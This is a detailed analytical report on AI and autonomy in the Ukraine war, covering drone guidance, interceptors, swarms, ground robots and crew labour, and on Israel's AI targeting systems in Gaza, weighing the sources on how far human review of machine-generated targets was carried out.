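The missing radio is strong evidence that nobody approves or cancels the attack after launch, but weaker evidence about who selects the target. If the crew loaded a picture and the location of one particular rocket launcher before take-off, a person would have selected the target, and the Pentagon's directive would class the drone as semi-autonomous. If the crew loaded only a search area and a list of vehicle types, the drone would select the target itself.

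Reports of the drones' behaviour favour the second explanation. However, they come from Ukrainian observers, who can see where a V2U flies and what it hits but not the instructions its crew gave it. Bondar compared open sources with interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and did not use classified information, and her word "likely" fairly describes the strength of the evidence.

Some Russian claims about other autonomous drones have proved unfounded. The manufacturer Kronshtadt began advertising coordinated drone swarms in 2021, but Bondar found no verifiable sign that anyone had used them in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined the company's Orion drone did not find the kind of advanced onboard computer that such software typically needs.

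### Shahed-type drones and the interceptors that hunt them

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities and infrastructure. The basic version flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. In December 2024, Ukrainian military sources told Western media that Russia had started to equip some of these drones with AI, according to Bondar's opinion article in Breaking Defense, *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms*.

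A computer found in a drone's wreckage doesn't show how autonomous the drone was, because it might have kept the drone on course without satellite navigation, steered it towards a building the crew chose, or searched for a target without the crew choosing one. Such parts are easy to buy. Bondar's 2026 study covers 705 AI-related components from Russian drones. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, and more than half came from companies based in the United States.

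Ukraine has automated much of its defence against these drones because they are getting faster. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes Russia's growing use of jet-powered models alongside the slower propeller-driven ones. *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports Syrskyi's warning that Russia planned to use jets for half of its drone strikes. The jet-powered Geran-4 reaches 500 to 600 kilometres per hour, according to *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). At 600 kilometres per hour, it travels about 330 metres in two seconds, which leaves a human pilot very little time to correct an interceptor's course. Russia has also started to attach jammers to attack drones so that interceptors lose their pilots' signals.

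In June 2026 the defence ministry said that a Brave1 company had built an interceptor system that automates 95% of the process, from launch to the destruction of a Shahed-type drone. The system had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. The operator clicks on an incoming drone on a screen, and the interceptor flies towards it, recognises it on the approach and steers into it.

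The ministry did not explain what the 95% measures. The only remaining human step is selecting the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American definition. Syrskyi said interceptor drones destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May, but his total covers interceptors in general and doesn't measure how well the new system works.

Autonomy is comparatively safe to introduce in air defence because the target carries no crew and few civilian objects fly at several hundred kilometres per hour over a country at war. The main dangers are that the system attacks a friendly aircraft or that wreckage falls on people below.

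### How Ukraine buys and improves these systems

Ukraine increasingly uses competitive trials to choose which drones to buy. Brave1 and the defence ministry write a test for each class of drone, and companies without a government contract can enter. If a drone performs well in near-combat conditions, contracting begins immediately, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukraine Tests Extended-Range FPV Drones Capable of Operating Through Electronic Warfare*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* describes one such trial, in which drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 kilometres and attacked targets under several kinds of jamming. Some completed the full programme, but the ministry published no hit rates.

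The six companies that passed the September guidance test received recommendations for procurement, which are not yet orders. Ukraine has also begun to approve guidance modules as separate products, so the army can add one to an existing drone rather than wait for a new model.

Frontline units also influence demand, because they earn "e-points" that they can exchange for drones and equipment on a government marketplace. Soldiers who fly drones with The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module earn extra points, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning*. One point is worth about $242, and a Vyriy-10 drone with the module costs $448, so two points pay for a replacement. This bonus may account for part of the growth in AI-guided strikes, since it gives units a reason to use the module even when a manual drone would be enough.

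Guidance software also needs pictures of the vehicles it will have to recognise at the front, and Ukraine has unusually many. CSIS traces Ukraine's data programme to volunteers who collected video from fixed roadside cameras in 2022 and trained software to recognise Russian vehicles. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, the roadside footage became less useful, and the volunteers turned to drone video. The group later became the Avengers team within Delta, the defence ministry's battlefield information system.

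The team built a large collection of images, all labelled by the same rules. A drone manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its drone, for instance in altitude, camera type or resolution. Once the ministry has vetted the company, the developers train their model on the selected footage inside a protected environment, so sensitive material doesn't leave the ministry's control. The model is then tested on images that weren't used to train it, to measure how often it makes mistakes. For a particular tank, the test images might show it in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net.

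Zvook is a network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound. When Russia introduces a new drone or missile, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of it, and then updates all the stations remotely. Visual recognition also needs new examples, because armies keep changing their camouflage and decoys.

Russia relies more on experiments at the front. Bondar reports that volunteers and civilian engineers build drones such as the Molniya, and the state pays for mass production of those that work. Beskrestnov believes that Russia used its early V2U attacks partly to train the drone's software, which would mean that Russia has been testing target selection where mistakes can kill people.

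### Evidence that drones choose human targets unaided

Ukraine says that a person decides on every strike. The defence ministry repeated this when it announced the September test, and CSIS found in 2025 that people still made the decisions to engage targets. But Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon at the time, so an official could truthfully say that a human made the decision even if that person chose only an area and let the drone find a target there.

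Some accounts suggest that this already happens with vehicles. An expert interviewed by UNN in September 2026 said that AI helps to select and recognise targets in almost every video of Ukrainian drones striking Russian supply vehicles at long range. He was interpreting published footage, which can't show whether a pilot had marked the truck beforehand.

Technology that can search for people also exists. According to CSIS, ZIR System's software can recognise infantry as well as vehicles, and a user can upload a mission to find and attack targets within a set zone without communication. The company was still working towards full autonomy when CSIS described the software. Kokhanovskyy's account of a Ukrainian test without human oversight remains unconfirmed.

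The evidence that drones select their own targets is stronger for Russia, though it mainly concerns objects rather than people. Judging from captured V2Us, the drones probably select vehicles or other equipment by themselves. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, the software probably picked out propane tanks, and nothing suggests that it selected the three civilians who died.

No publicly documented case establishes that a drone from either side searched for, selected and attacked a person without human involvement. Proof would be difficult to obtain because a video of a drone diving at a soldier looks the same whether a pilot marked him or the software found him. An investigator would need the drone's mission file or flight record, and the attack usually destroys the computer that holds them. Even an intact computer may be hard to read, because Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt their software to stop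 Russia from copying it.

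## Does autonomy reduce the number of soldiers needed?

Ukraine has too few infantry to hold its positions and too few trained drone crews. Autonomy mainly helps with the shortage of crews, because it reduces the time and skill each strike takes. But people still carry, arm, launch and repair the drones, and Ukraine and Russia both keep recruiting for their drone units.

### The shortage of soldiers

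About 1 million people serve in Ukraine's armed forces, but only a small fraction of them are at the front. Some units are at half strength, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters* (2026). A deputy commander of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, known as Afer, said his unit was at about half its intended strength while its area of responsibility had doubled. Some soldiers had spent up to a year at the front with little chance of relief. In 2025 Bohdan Krotevich, a former staff officer of the Azov Brigade, said in RFE/RL's *Ukraine’s Infantry Crisis* that at most 12 fighters held sections 5 to 10 kilometres wide.

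Ukraine was then recruiting an estimated 17,000 to 24,000 people a month, while Russia was recruiting about 30,000. Desertion offsets much of the Ukrainian intake. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's AWOL and military desertion crisis* reports a record 21,602 cases of desertion or absence without leave in October 2025, although some soldiers go absent only to switch units. In early 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said about 200,000 soldiers were absent and about 2 million men were evading service. Prosecutors stopped publishing their figures in November 2025, so it is hard to tell whether the losses have slowed.

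Putin says Russia has about 700,000 men fighting in Ukraine. The Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw estimated in 2025 that Ukraine had no more than 300,000 on the front lines. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Putin's probably includes support troops further back. Russia also struggles to find soldiers and relies on high pay to attract volunteers.

Drone pilots are a small part of either army. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* roughly estimates that Ukraine has 25,000 to 40,000 active combat pilots, in a drone programme that involves about 80,000 people. In April 2026 Ukraine set out to recruit another 15,000 people for its specialised drone units, according to Airforce Technology's *Ukraine wants 15,000 recruits to help create drone ‘kill zone’*.

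A new pilot needs about three and a half months of training. *Teaching the humans in the loop*, a London School of Economics study (Matlack and Gill, 2026), describes 51 days of basic military training, then five weeks at a centre for beginners. Recruits to the 1st Azov Corps spend another three to four weeks on the type of drone they will fly. Kyiv Post's figure of one to two months probably leaves out the basic training.

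Ukraine trained more than 5,000 drone operators in 2025, according to UNN's *In 2025, Ukraine trained over 5,000 drone operators*. The figure seems to cover only courses organised by the defence ministry and its partners. Matlack and Gill found that three large volunteer organisations alone had trained over 250,000 people since 2022, in skills including flying, engineering and navigation. Many of those people will have taken a short course rather than full pilot training, but the official figure still understates how many people Ukraine trains.

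### The jobs in a drone crew

A typical FPV strike team has three to six people, according to the defence-technology outlet Resilience Media. The pilot flies the drone, and a navigator helps to map the terrain and track targets (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A munitions specialist attaches the explosive. Euromaidan Press' *New “spotter” specialists join Ukraine’s drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025) reports that the Ukrainian unit K-2 trains these specialists from scratch in two weeks, and that they work from the same positions as the pilots.

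Some crews need more people. If a second drone relays the radio signal, someone has to launch it, keep it in position and change its batteries throughout the mission, according to the drone company RSI Europe. A mobile crew also needs at least a driver. But one person can do two jobs. The Ukrainian Ground Forces' vacancy notice *FPV Drone Operator/Technician* advertises for someone who both flies drones in combat and repairs them.

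| Job | What autonomy does to it |
|---|---|
| Pilot | Shortens it. Software can fly the route or the final approach, but a person usually still chooses the target. |
| Navigator | Shortens it. Software can plan routes, but somebody has to follow the wider situation. |
| Relay pilot | Could remove it if the strike drone finds its own way to the target area. With terminal guidance alone, the pilot still needs a signal until the lock. |
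| Munitions specialist | Leaves it. The specialist prepares fewer drones for each hit if more of them succeed. |
| Driver | Leaves it. |
| Repair technician | Leaves it, and adds a camera, a computer and software to look after. |

Most of the remaining jobs involve physical work close to the front. RSI Europe warns that a crew can operate without some of its members, but it will work more slowly and make more mistakes.

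### Terminal guidance and inexperienced pilots

Matlack and Gill's interviewees commonly estimated that the pilot's skill accounts for up to 80% of a mission's success. This is a rule of thumb, and some of those who gave it run training schools, but it explains why armies want software that makes skill less important.

Terminal guidance handles the part of the flight where beginners are most likely to miss. It raises the hit rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%, by CSIS's unverified estimate. Training can also be much shorter. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that people can learn to use AI-guided drones in 30 minutes to a day, which has widened the pool of operators.

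A pilot can learn to lock onto a truck in half an hour, but that training doesn't teach them to find the truck, avoid jamming on the way or recognise a decoy. Guidance plausibly narrows the gap between beginners and experts, but nobody has shown by how much. None of these sources describes a trial in which both groups flew the same drones with and without guidance.

### What a higher hit rate saves in crew hours

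Suppose a crew of four attacks a target until it scores a hit, then moves on to the next. If every flight has the same chance of success, the average number of flights per hit is 1 divided by the hit rate. The crew therefore needs an average of 5 flights per hit at a 20% hit rate and about 1.4 at 70%.

Suppose also that each attempt takes all four crew members 30 minutes, including preparation. Without guidance, one hit takes 2.5 hours, or 10 person-hours. With guidance, it takes about 43 minutes, or 2.9 person-hours. Guidance saves 7.1 person-hours per hit, or 71%.

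Crews also spend time on tasks that a better hit rate doesn't shorten. For each target, the table adds two hours for finding it and one hour for travel and setup. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

| Time included | Hours of work per hit at 20% | Hours of work per hit at 70% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts only | 10 | 2.9 | 71% |
| Attempts and finding the target | 18 | 10.9 | 40% |
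| Attempts, finding the target and travel | 22 | 14.9 | 32% |

The saving is 7.1 hours in every row, but it becomes a smaller share of the work. If the crew spends most of its shift waiting for a reconnaissance drone to find a target, guidance mainly adds to its waiting time. The crew also still has four members, because somebody must arm and launch the drones however accurate they are.

The example leaves out the work saved in supplying the crew. A crew usually loses the drone and its explosive when it misses, so one that uses 1.4 drones per hit instead of 5 needs fewer deliveries.

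### One operator and several drones

If finding targets takes most of the time, automating reconnaissance could save more labour than automating terminal guidance. Andrii Chulyk, head of the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, says in Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80% of the current need for autonomy. His company sells modules for this purpose. A small drone flies to an observation point by itself, stays there for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, while the pilot only turns the camera. One person can therefore watch through several drones.

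Autonomy can similarly reduce the number of pilots needed for heavy bombers, because pilots spend most of their time flying them to and from targets. A target may be 35 to 60 kilometres away, or more than 25 minutes of flying in each direction, so five pilots flying one bomber each spend more than four hours in total on the journeys. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, uses route-planning software so that one pilot can handle up to five bombers, connecting to each for a few minutes to line up the strike. This frees up to four pilots, but people are still needed to load the bombs.

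The Ukrainian company Swarmer goes further by letting drones coordinate with one another. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, relays a Wall Street Journal report on a night attack with three drones. The operator sets a search area, and one drone scouts it, identifies a target and plots a route. After the operator orders the attack, the other drones determine which goes first and when to release their bombs, for instance along a trench.

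Such a mission takes three people (a planner, a navigator and an operator) instead of nine. For a group of three drones, that is one person per drone instead of three. These figures don't appear to include everybody who handles the drones on the ground. Swarmer's co-founder Serhii Kupriienko says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) that one operator could control 20 drones or more, but that each drone needs a team to carry, prepare and check it, and "this is what limits the scale." He also claims that a school leaver can learn the system in half an hour.

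Kupriienko says a person always makes the final decision to strike, but also that the software can change the target by itself. He doesn't explain whether the operator then has to approve the new target. In blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), Alex Fink, the company's chief executive, says that either pilots carry out the attacks by hand, or operators select the targets and the drones attack them autonomously. He doesn't want the software to judge which targets matter.

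Other developers divide the work between operator and software differently. Sine Engineering's Pasika system sends FPV drones to an area where they circle until the operator identifies targets and orders them to strike, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones for which the operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes that avoid collisions. The operator flies each drone by hand only in the final minutes. The Russian state corporation Rostec claims in Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026) that the first drone to spot a target passes it to the others, which then strike simultaneously. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and cites only the developers.

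| System | Drones per operator | How far it has come | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasar's Group bombers | Up to 5 | In use | Euromaidan Press |
| Swarmer | Usually 3, up to 8 in operations, up to 25 in tests | Small-scale combat use | Cherevko |
| Pasika | Not given | Small-scale combat use | The Straits Times |
| Cargo drone groups | Not given | In use by at least one battalion | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
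| Rostec's Supercam system | Up to 10 | Tested, according to its developer | Sputnik |

Drone swarms are still rare. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, finds that neither army has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. In May 2026 Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said that they were in a test phase. Swarmer said in 2025 that units had tested its systems in more than 82,000 combat missions, but that total may include flights by single drones.

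Price may keep armies dependent on drone pilots for some time. Chulyk estimates that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night-vision FPV drone that locks onto its target. An army would pay more for each drone in order to need fewer pilots, and Ukraine's government already can't afford everything the country's factories could make. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law calls swarms "completely overrated", though his company sells the cheaper kind of guidance.

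### Ground robots for supply, evacuation and defence

FPV drones have made driving near the front so dangerous that Ukrainian units now use small tracked or wheeled robots to deliver ammunition, food and water. According to figures from Ukrainian officials, monthly missions grew more than tenfold, from 2,931 in November 2025 (Kabachynskyi, *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month*, 2026) to 31,398 in October 2026, or about 1,000 a day (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026).

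Nobody has published how many soldiers these robot trips replace. One trip may replace a driver and a vehicle or several people on foot, or it may make a delivery that no commander would have risked sending people to make. Units earn e-points for each mission they log, so they have a reason to make many short trips.

Most of the reduction in soldiers comes from remote control rather than autonomy. A person usually steers the ground robot from a safer place. According to an expert quoted by Defense One (2025), crews often fly a drone overhead to guide it, which can require a second pilot. Robots made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid drive themselves only across short stretches without a signal before the operator takes over again, because cratered dirt tracks are much harder for software to navigate than marked roads.

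In October 2026 a robot in the Kharkiv sector made a 19-kilometre supply run on its own, the first of its kind according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports that the soldiers first had to scan the route with a laser sensor to build a 3D model of it. The robot still had an operator, but the soldiers said the software let operators concentrate on mines and enemy drones.

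Robots are used much less often for evacuation than for supply. Over the summer of 2026, one special operations unit used robots to evacuate 45 troops and deliver more than 41 tonnes of supplies, according to London Business News' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026), citing military intelligence. But robots carry out at most 0.3% of all medical evacuations, UA.News reports. A Ukrainian company that makes both robots and armoured vehicles says robots only complement the vehicles (Mukhina, 2026, *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both*). Ukraine has an 80% shortage of armoured vehicles for medical evacuation.

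An armed robot can also hold a position, and one with a machine gun reportedly did so for about 45 days, according to the Lowy Institute. Such a robot costs $10,000 to $30,000, Small Wars Journal reports, and its battery and ammunition limit what it can do. But only "a very small number" of robots fight, according to the manufacturer Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 to Ukraine's forces (Rozouvan 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). In the units with the most robots, about 19 out of 20 tasks are supply or evacuation (Farr 2026, *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*).

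### Whether soldiers become unnecessary or change jobs

Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, makes the boldest claim about robots replacing soldiers. According to the Lowy Institute, he argues that units which make full use of ground robots could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. His corps has more experience with armed robots than most, and using robots for supply runs and guard shifts exposes fewer infantry to danger.

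The army as a whole shows no such drop yet. In October 2026, the month robots set their record, Ukrainian commanders still described units at half strength. The shortage might be worse without robots, so this doesn't refute Biletskyi. But the Da Vinci Wolves were among the first to control cargo drones in groups, and Afer still says they need at least twice as many men just to hold their positions.

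The opposing view is that soldiers move from trenches to drone crews. Russia's drone forces grew from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by 1 May, according to Ukrainian commander Robert Brovdi in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026). Long War Journal's *Russian military launches recruitment drive for drone units* (2026) suggests that this growth could leave Russia's assault units short of men. Katola's *Foreign volunteers retrain as drone operators as Ukraine's battlefield changes* (2026) reports that some Western volunteers who came to fight on the ground for Ukraine are learning to fly FPV drones.

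These numbers show that drones need many people, but most drones still have a pilot at the controls, so autonomy didn't create most of these jobs. But Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade told Euromaidan Press that automated launches from ground robots cause technical problems and need more people.

The new jobs are also dangerous, since Russia's Rubicon teams hunt Ukrainian drone operators. Software that lets one person control several drones from further back could protect them. Richard Drake argues in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* that this would reduce both the number of operators near the front and the radio signals that reveal their positions.

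Autonomy may also lead to more attacks instead of smaller crews. In the last row of the crew-hours example, a commander could either do the same work with a third less labour or hit about 50% more targets with the same people. Ukraine has strong reasons to choose more targets. Matlack and Gill cite President Zelensky's goal of inflicting 50,000 Russian casualties a month, and units earn e-points for successful strikes. The Da Vinci Wolves made a similar choice with cargo. Their deliveries doubled within a month after they adopted group control, though they may also have received more drones. The defence ministry doesn't report that the battalion needed fewer people.

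More attacks don't necessarily solve the infantry shortage. Drones can stop an assault, but Ukraine lacks the troops to take advantage of the openings they create. The military analyst Taras Chmut, who heads a charity that supports the army, thinks the main problem is how Ukraine manages and deploys its soldiers. Fedorov's figures for the drone units support his view. The best 50 of about 400 units carry out 70% of the strikes, Fedorov said in Novinite's *Ukraine Admits Millions of Soldiers Have Deserted Military Service* (2026), so on average each makes about 16 times as many strikes as each of the other units. Guidance could help the weaker units catch up if their pilots miss too often, but would do little for a unit that lacks drones, targets or a competent commander.

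## How did Israel use AI to choose targets in Gaza?

During Israel's wars in Gaza, its air force could strike targets faster than intelligence analysts could find them. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) therefore built software that searches surveillance data for buildings and people to attack. Like other targeting systems, the software only recommends targets, and the dispute is over how carefully people checked these recommendations before aircraft bombed the targets.

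### The shortage of targets

In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. Some had served in earlier operations and said that the air force had no targets of military value left after three weeks of the 2014 war and ten days of the 2021 one. The magazine also collected the number of targets struck in each war:

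| War | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, up to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The last figure comes from the IDF's *Operational Update* (2023). By mid-December the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

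In 2019 the IDF set up a targeting division to prevent another shortage of targets. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes hundreds of soldiers and analysts who build a "bank" of targets before a war starts. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the IDF had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, he said, the division's AI-assisted "machine" produced 100 a day.

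Kochavi was probably comparing a quiet period with a war. The IDF struck more than 5,000 targets in 2014, five years before the division existed, so it could already find far more than 50 a year when it was fighting. Finding 100 a day would not have been enough to sustain the pace of strikes in 2023. The additional targets may have come from the existing target bank, from faster production or from ground troops, who also directed strikes. The IDF does not appear to have said how many of the 15,000 targets its software proposed.

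The number of targets also depends on how broadly the military defines a target. Israel struck 2,687 targets in the first five days of the 2023 war, and 1,329 of them were "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. One officer told +972 Magazine that in earlier operations his superiors had asked for high-rises in which half a floor could be linked to Hamas.

### The Gospel: buildings

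The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is software that recommends buildings and other physical objects to strike, including the homes of suspected militants. According to RUSI, the targeting division's data include drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and records of people's movements. The Gospel combines such data to produce its recommendations.

The IDF's descriptions of the Gospel differ. In November 2023 it said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". In what appears to be a longer version of the same statement, in NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel*, the IDF adds that AI produces a recommendation for a human researcher, and that the goal is for the recommendation to match the researcher's own identification completely. In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says only that the Gospel suggests objects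 an analyst might look into, and that it can't select or generate targets on its own.

Under the procedure in the later statement, an analyst examines the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer approves the target. An operational commander, never the analyst who identified the target, then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the expected civilian harm.

A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that someone looks over each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Another, who had worked in the targeting division, said staff followed a checklist and felt judged by the number of targets they produced. Both accounts include a human check, so the disagreement is about its quality. A high rate of agreement between analysts and the machine wouldn't show that the check was good, because approving every suggestion would also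 produce a high rate.

### Lavender: people

Lavender identifies people as potential targets. For *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said that before October 2023 the IDF had marked only senior militants to be killed in their homes. After the Hamas attack, they said, it extended this to every member of Hamas's military wing, but it did not know who most of the junior members were, and Lavender was meant to identify them.

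According to these officers, the software used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned which characteristics known militants had in common, then gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target.

The characteristics Lavender looks for are secret. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the commander of the signals-intelligence unit 8200, describes a very similar "target machine" and gives examples such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses. Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed a talk by another officer of the unit and concluded that he was describing Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. He described a method called positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers give the program a list of suspected militants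 and a much larger group of people about whom nothing is confirmed. The program then looks for people in the second group who resemble those in the first. It has no list of confirmed civilians to learn from.

Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked people who merely resembled militants, including police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The score also depends on who is on the original list. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the list included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

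About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The sources said the IDF then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

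The IDF rejects this account. In an April 2024 reply to The Guardian, it wrote that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people soldiers may attack. It also said it does not use AI that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. Its rules require analysts to verify every target independently.

The IDF's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with what one of its own officers said in public. At a Tel Aviv conference in 2023, Colonel Yoav, who commanded Unit 8200's AI centre, described a system that uses a list of people already incriminated to find "dangerous people". Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him as saying that it takes seconds to do what used to take hundreds of investigators several weeks. According to Abraham, he also said in the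 talk that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. The IDF could mean that Lavender is a different tool, or that only a human's conclusion counts as an identification, but it has not publicly explained the discrepancy.

Yoav also said that people make the final decisions, which supports the IDF's account of the rule. This does not show whether officers followed the rule in the autumn of 2023, because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did. Records of how long analysts spent on each target could settle this, but the IDF does not appear to have released any.

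### "Where's Daddy?": alerts when a person is at home

Abraham reported that a third system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people whom the IDF had already marked and signalled when they entered the family home. Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, says the system mainly used mobile phone locations and sent its alerts to an operator. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said there was very little human involvement after that. According to B., a marked man "immediately became a target" once he was at home, and the air force bombed him and his house.

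Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works. The IDF's two statements don't mention the tool. In its April 2024 reply, the IDF rejected the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes", which leaves open whether the IDF tracks people to their homes.

The alert is based on a phone's location, and the man may be somewhere else. People in Gaza often swapped phones during the war, lost them or gave them to relatives. Positions calculated from phone masts are also imprecise, and damage to Gaza's telephone network made them less precise. A man could also leave between the alert and the bombing. Abraham reports that on several occasions officers did not check in real time whether the target was in the house, and the bomb hit when he was not there.

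The officers said the IDF preferred to attack militants at home because they were easier to find there. The IDF was already doing this in the 2014 war, before it had the software. The dead in that war included 606 Palestinians from families whose homes were bombed, about a quarter of the civilians killed.

### Which reports have support beyond unnamed officers

Intelligence officers can rarely speak openly about targeting, so anonymity alone is no reason to dismiss them. Some of the best-known numbers nevertheless come from very few people:

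| Claim | Unnamed officers | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Software rates people by how closely they resemble known militants | Six described Lavender's role | Colonel Yoav's public talk; Sariel's book |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four | Not independently confirmed |
| 90% of a checked sample were affiliated with Hamas | Number not given | Not independently confirmed |
| Review took about 20 seconds | One, about his own work | Not independently confirmed |
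| Officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two | Other people familiar with IDF practice say the limits rose |
| Software signals when a marked person is at home | Several | Human Rights Watch confirmed the function |

The people in the fifth row spoke to The Washington Post, whose report the NZ Herald republished. The report drew on more than a dozen interviews, and some of those quoted thought automation had made the higher limits possible.

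### What 37,000 names, 20 seconds and 10% errors amount to

Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or about two days for ten officers working ten hours a day. At half an hour per person, the same officers would need about six months. Such short reviews almost eliminate the shortage of analysts' time, but they leave no time to read the intelligence on each person.

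The 206 hours are a calculation, and nobody has reported that officers reviewed the whole list. B. said that the list peaked at 37,000 people and that its size changed constantly as officers moved the threshold. The IDF did not attack everyone on the list.

An error rate of 10% would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. That rate came from a small sample. If the sample contained 300 people, the true number could be between about 2,400 and 5,000 because of sampling error alone.

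A bigger problem is that officers changed the score threshold. B. said that they attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets, and that the system at times flagged civil defence workers and police. People with lower scores are more likely to be misidentified than those with the highest scores, so an error rate measured at one threshold doesn't apply at another.

The size of the list also suggests that the error rate at the peak was above 10%. If 90% of the names were correct, the list included 33,300 militants, while Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Lavender was also used to identify Islamic Jihad members, so both numbers could be right, but only if the list included a very large share of both groups. Another explanation for the list's size is that the IDF used a broader definition of membership than the one used in the estimate.

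Even an accurate error rate would leave out a lot:

- It depends on the definition of a militant. If the checkers counted a civil defence worker employed by the Hamas government as affiliated with Hamas, he would be a correct result in the sample, although the law of war normally protects him as a civilian.
- The checkers relied on Israeli intelligence. If an informant had wrongly named someone, the machine and the checker could make the same mistake.
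- It doesn't show how many militants Lavender missed.
- It doesn't cover later mistakes, such as following the wrong phone or bombing the house after the man has left.
- It doesn't count the other people in the house. A strike that kills a real militant and his five children is a correct identification.

Nobody has published an error rate for human analysts doing the same work, so Lavender's accuracy can't be compared with theirs. B. trusted Lavender more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. The IDF says that its tools make analysis more precise and errors less likely, and that it needs them because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides among civilians. These are serious arguments for software that helps analysts, but they don't justify skipping the analysts' check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI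 in Gaza* argues that machine learning could in theory make targeting much more accurate, but finds no sign that the IDF corrected the model while using it.

### How many civilian deaths commanders would accept

Commanders decide how many civilian deaths they will accept for a target, and that number can matter more than the software's accuracy. Suppose an air force bombs the homes of 100 men marked by its software. Ten of the men are civilians, and each strike also kills two bystanders, so 210 civilians die. With perfect software, the ten men and the 20 bystanders killed with them would survive, leaving 180 civilian deaths. If the software stayed the same but each strike killed one bystander instead of two, 110 civilians would die.

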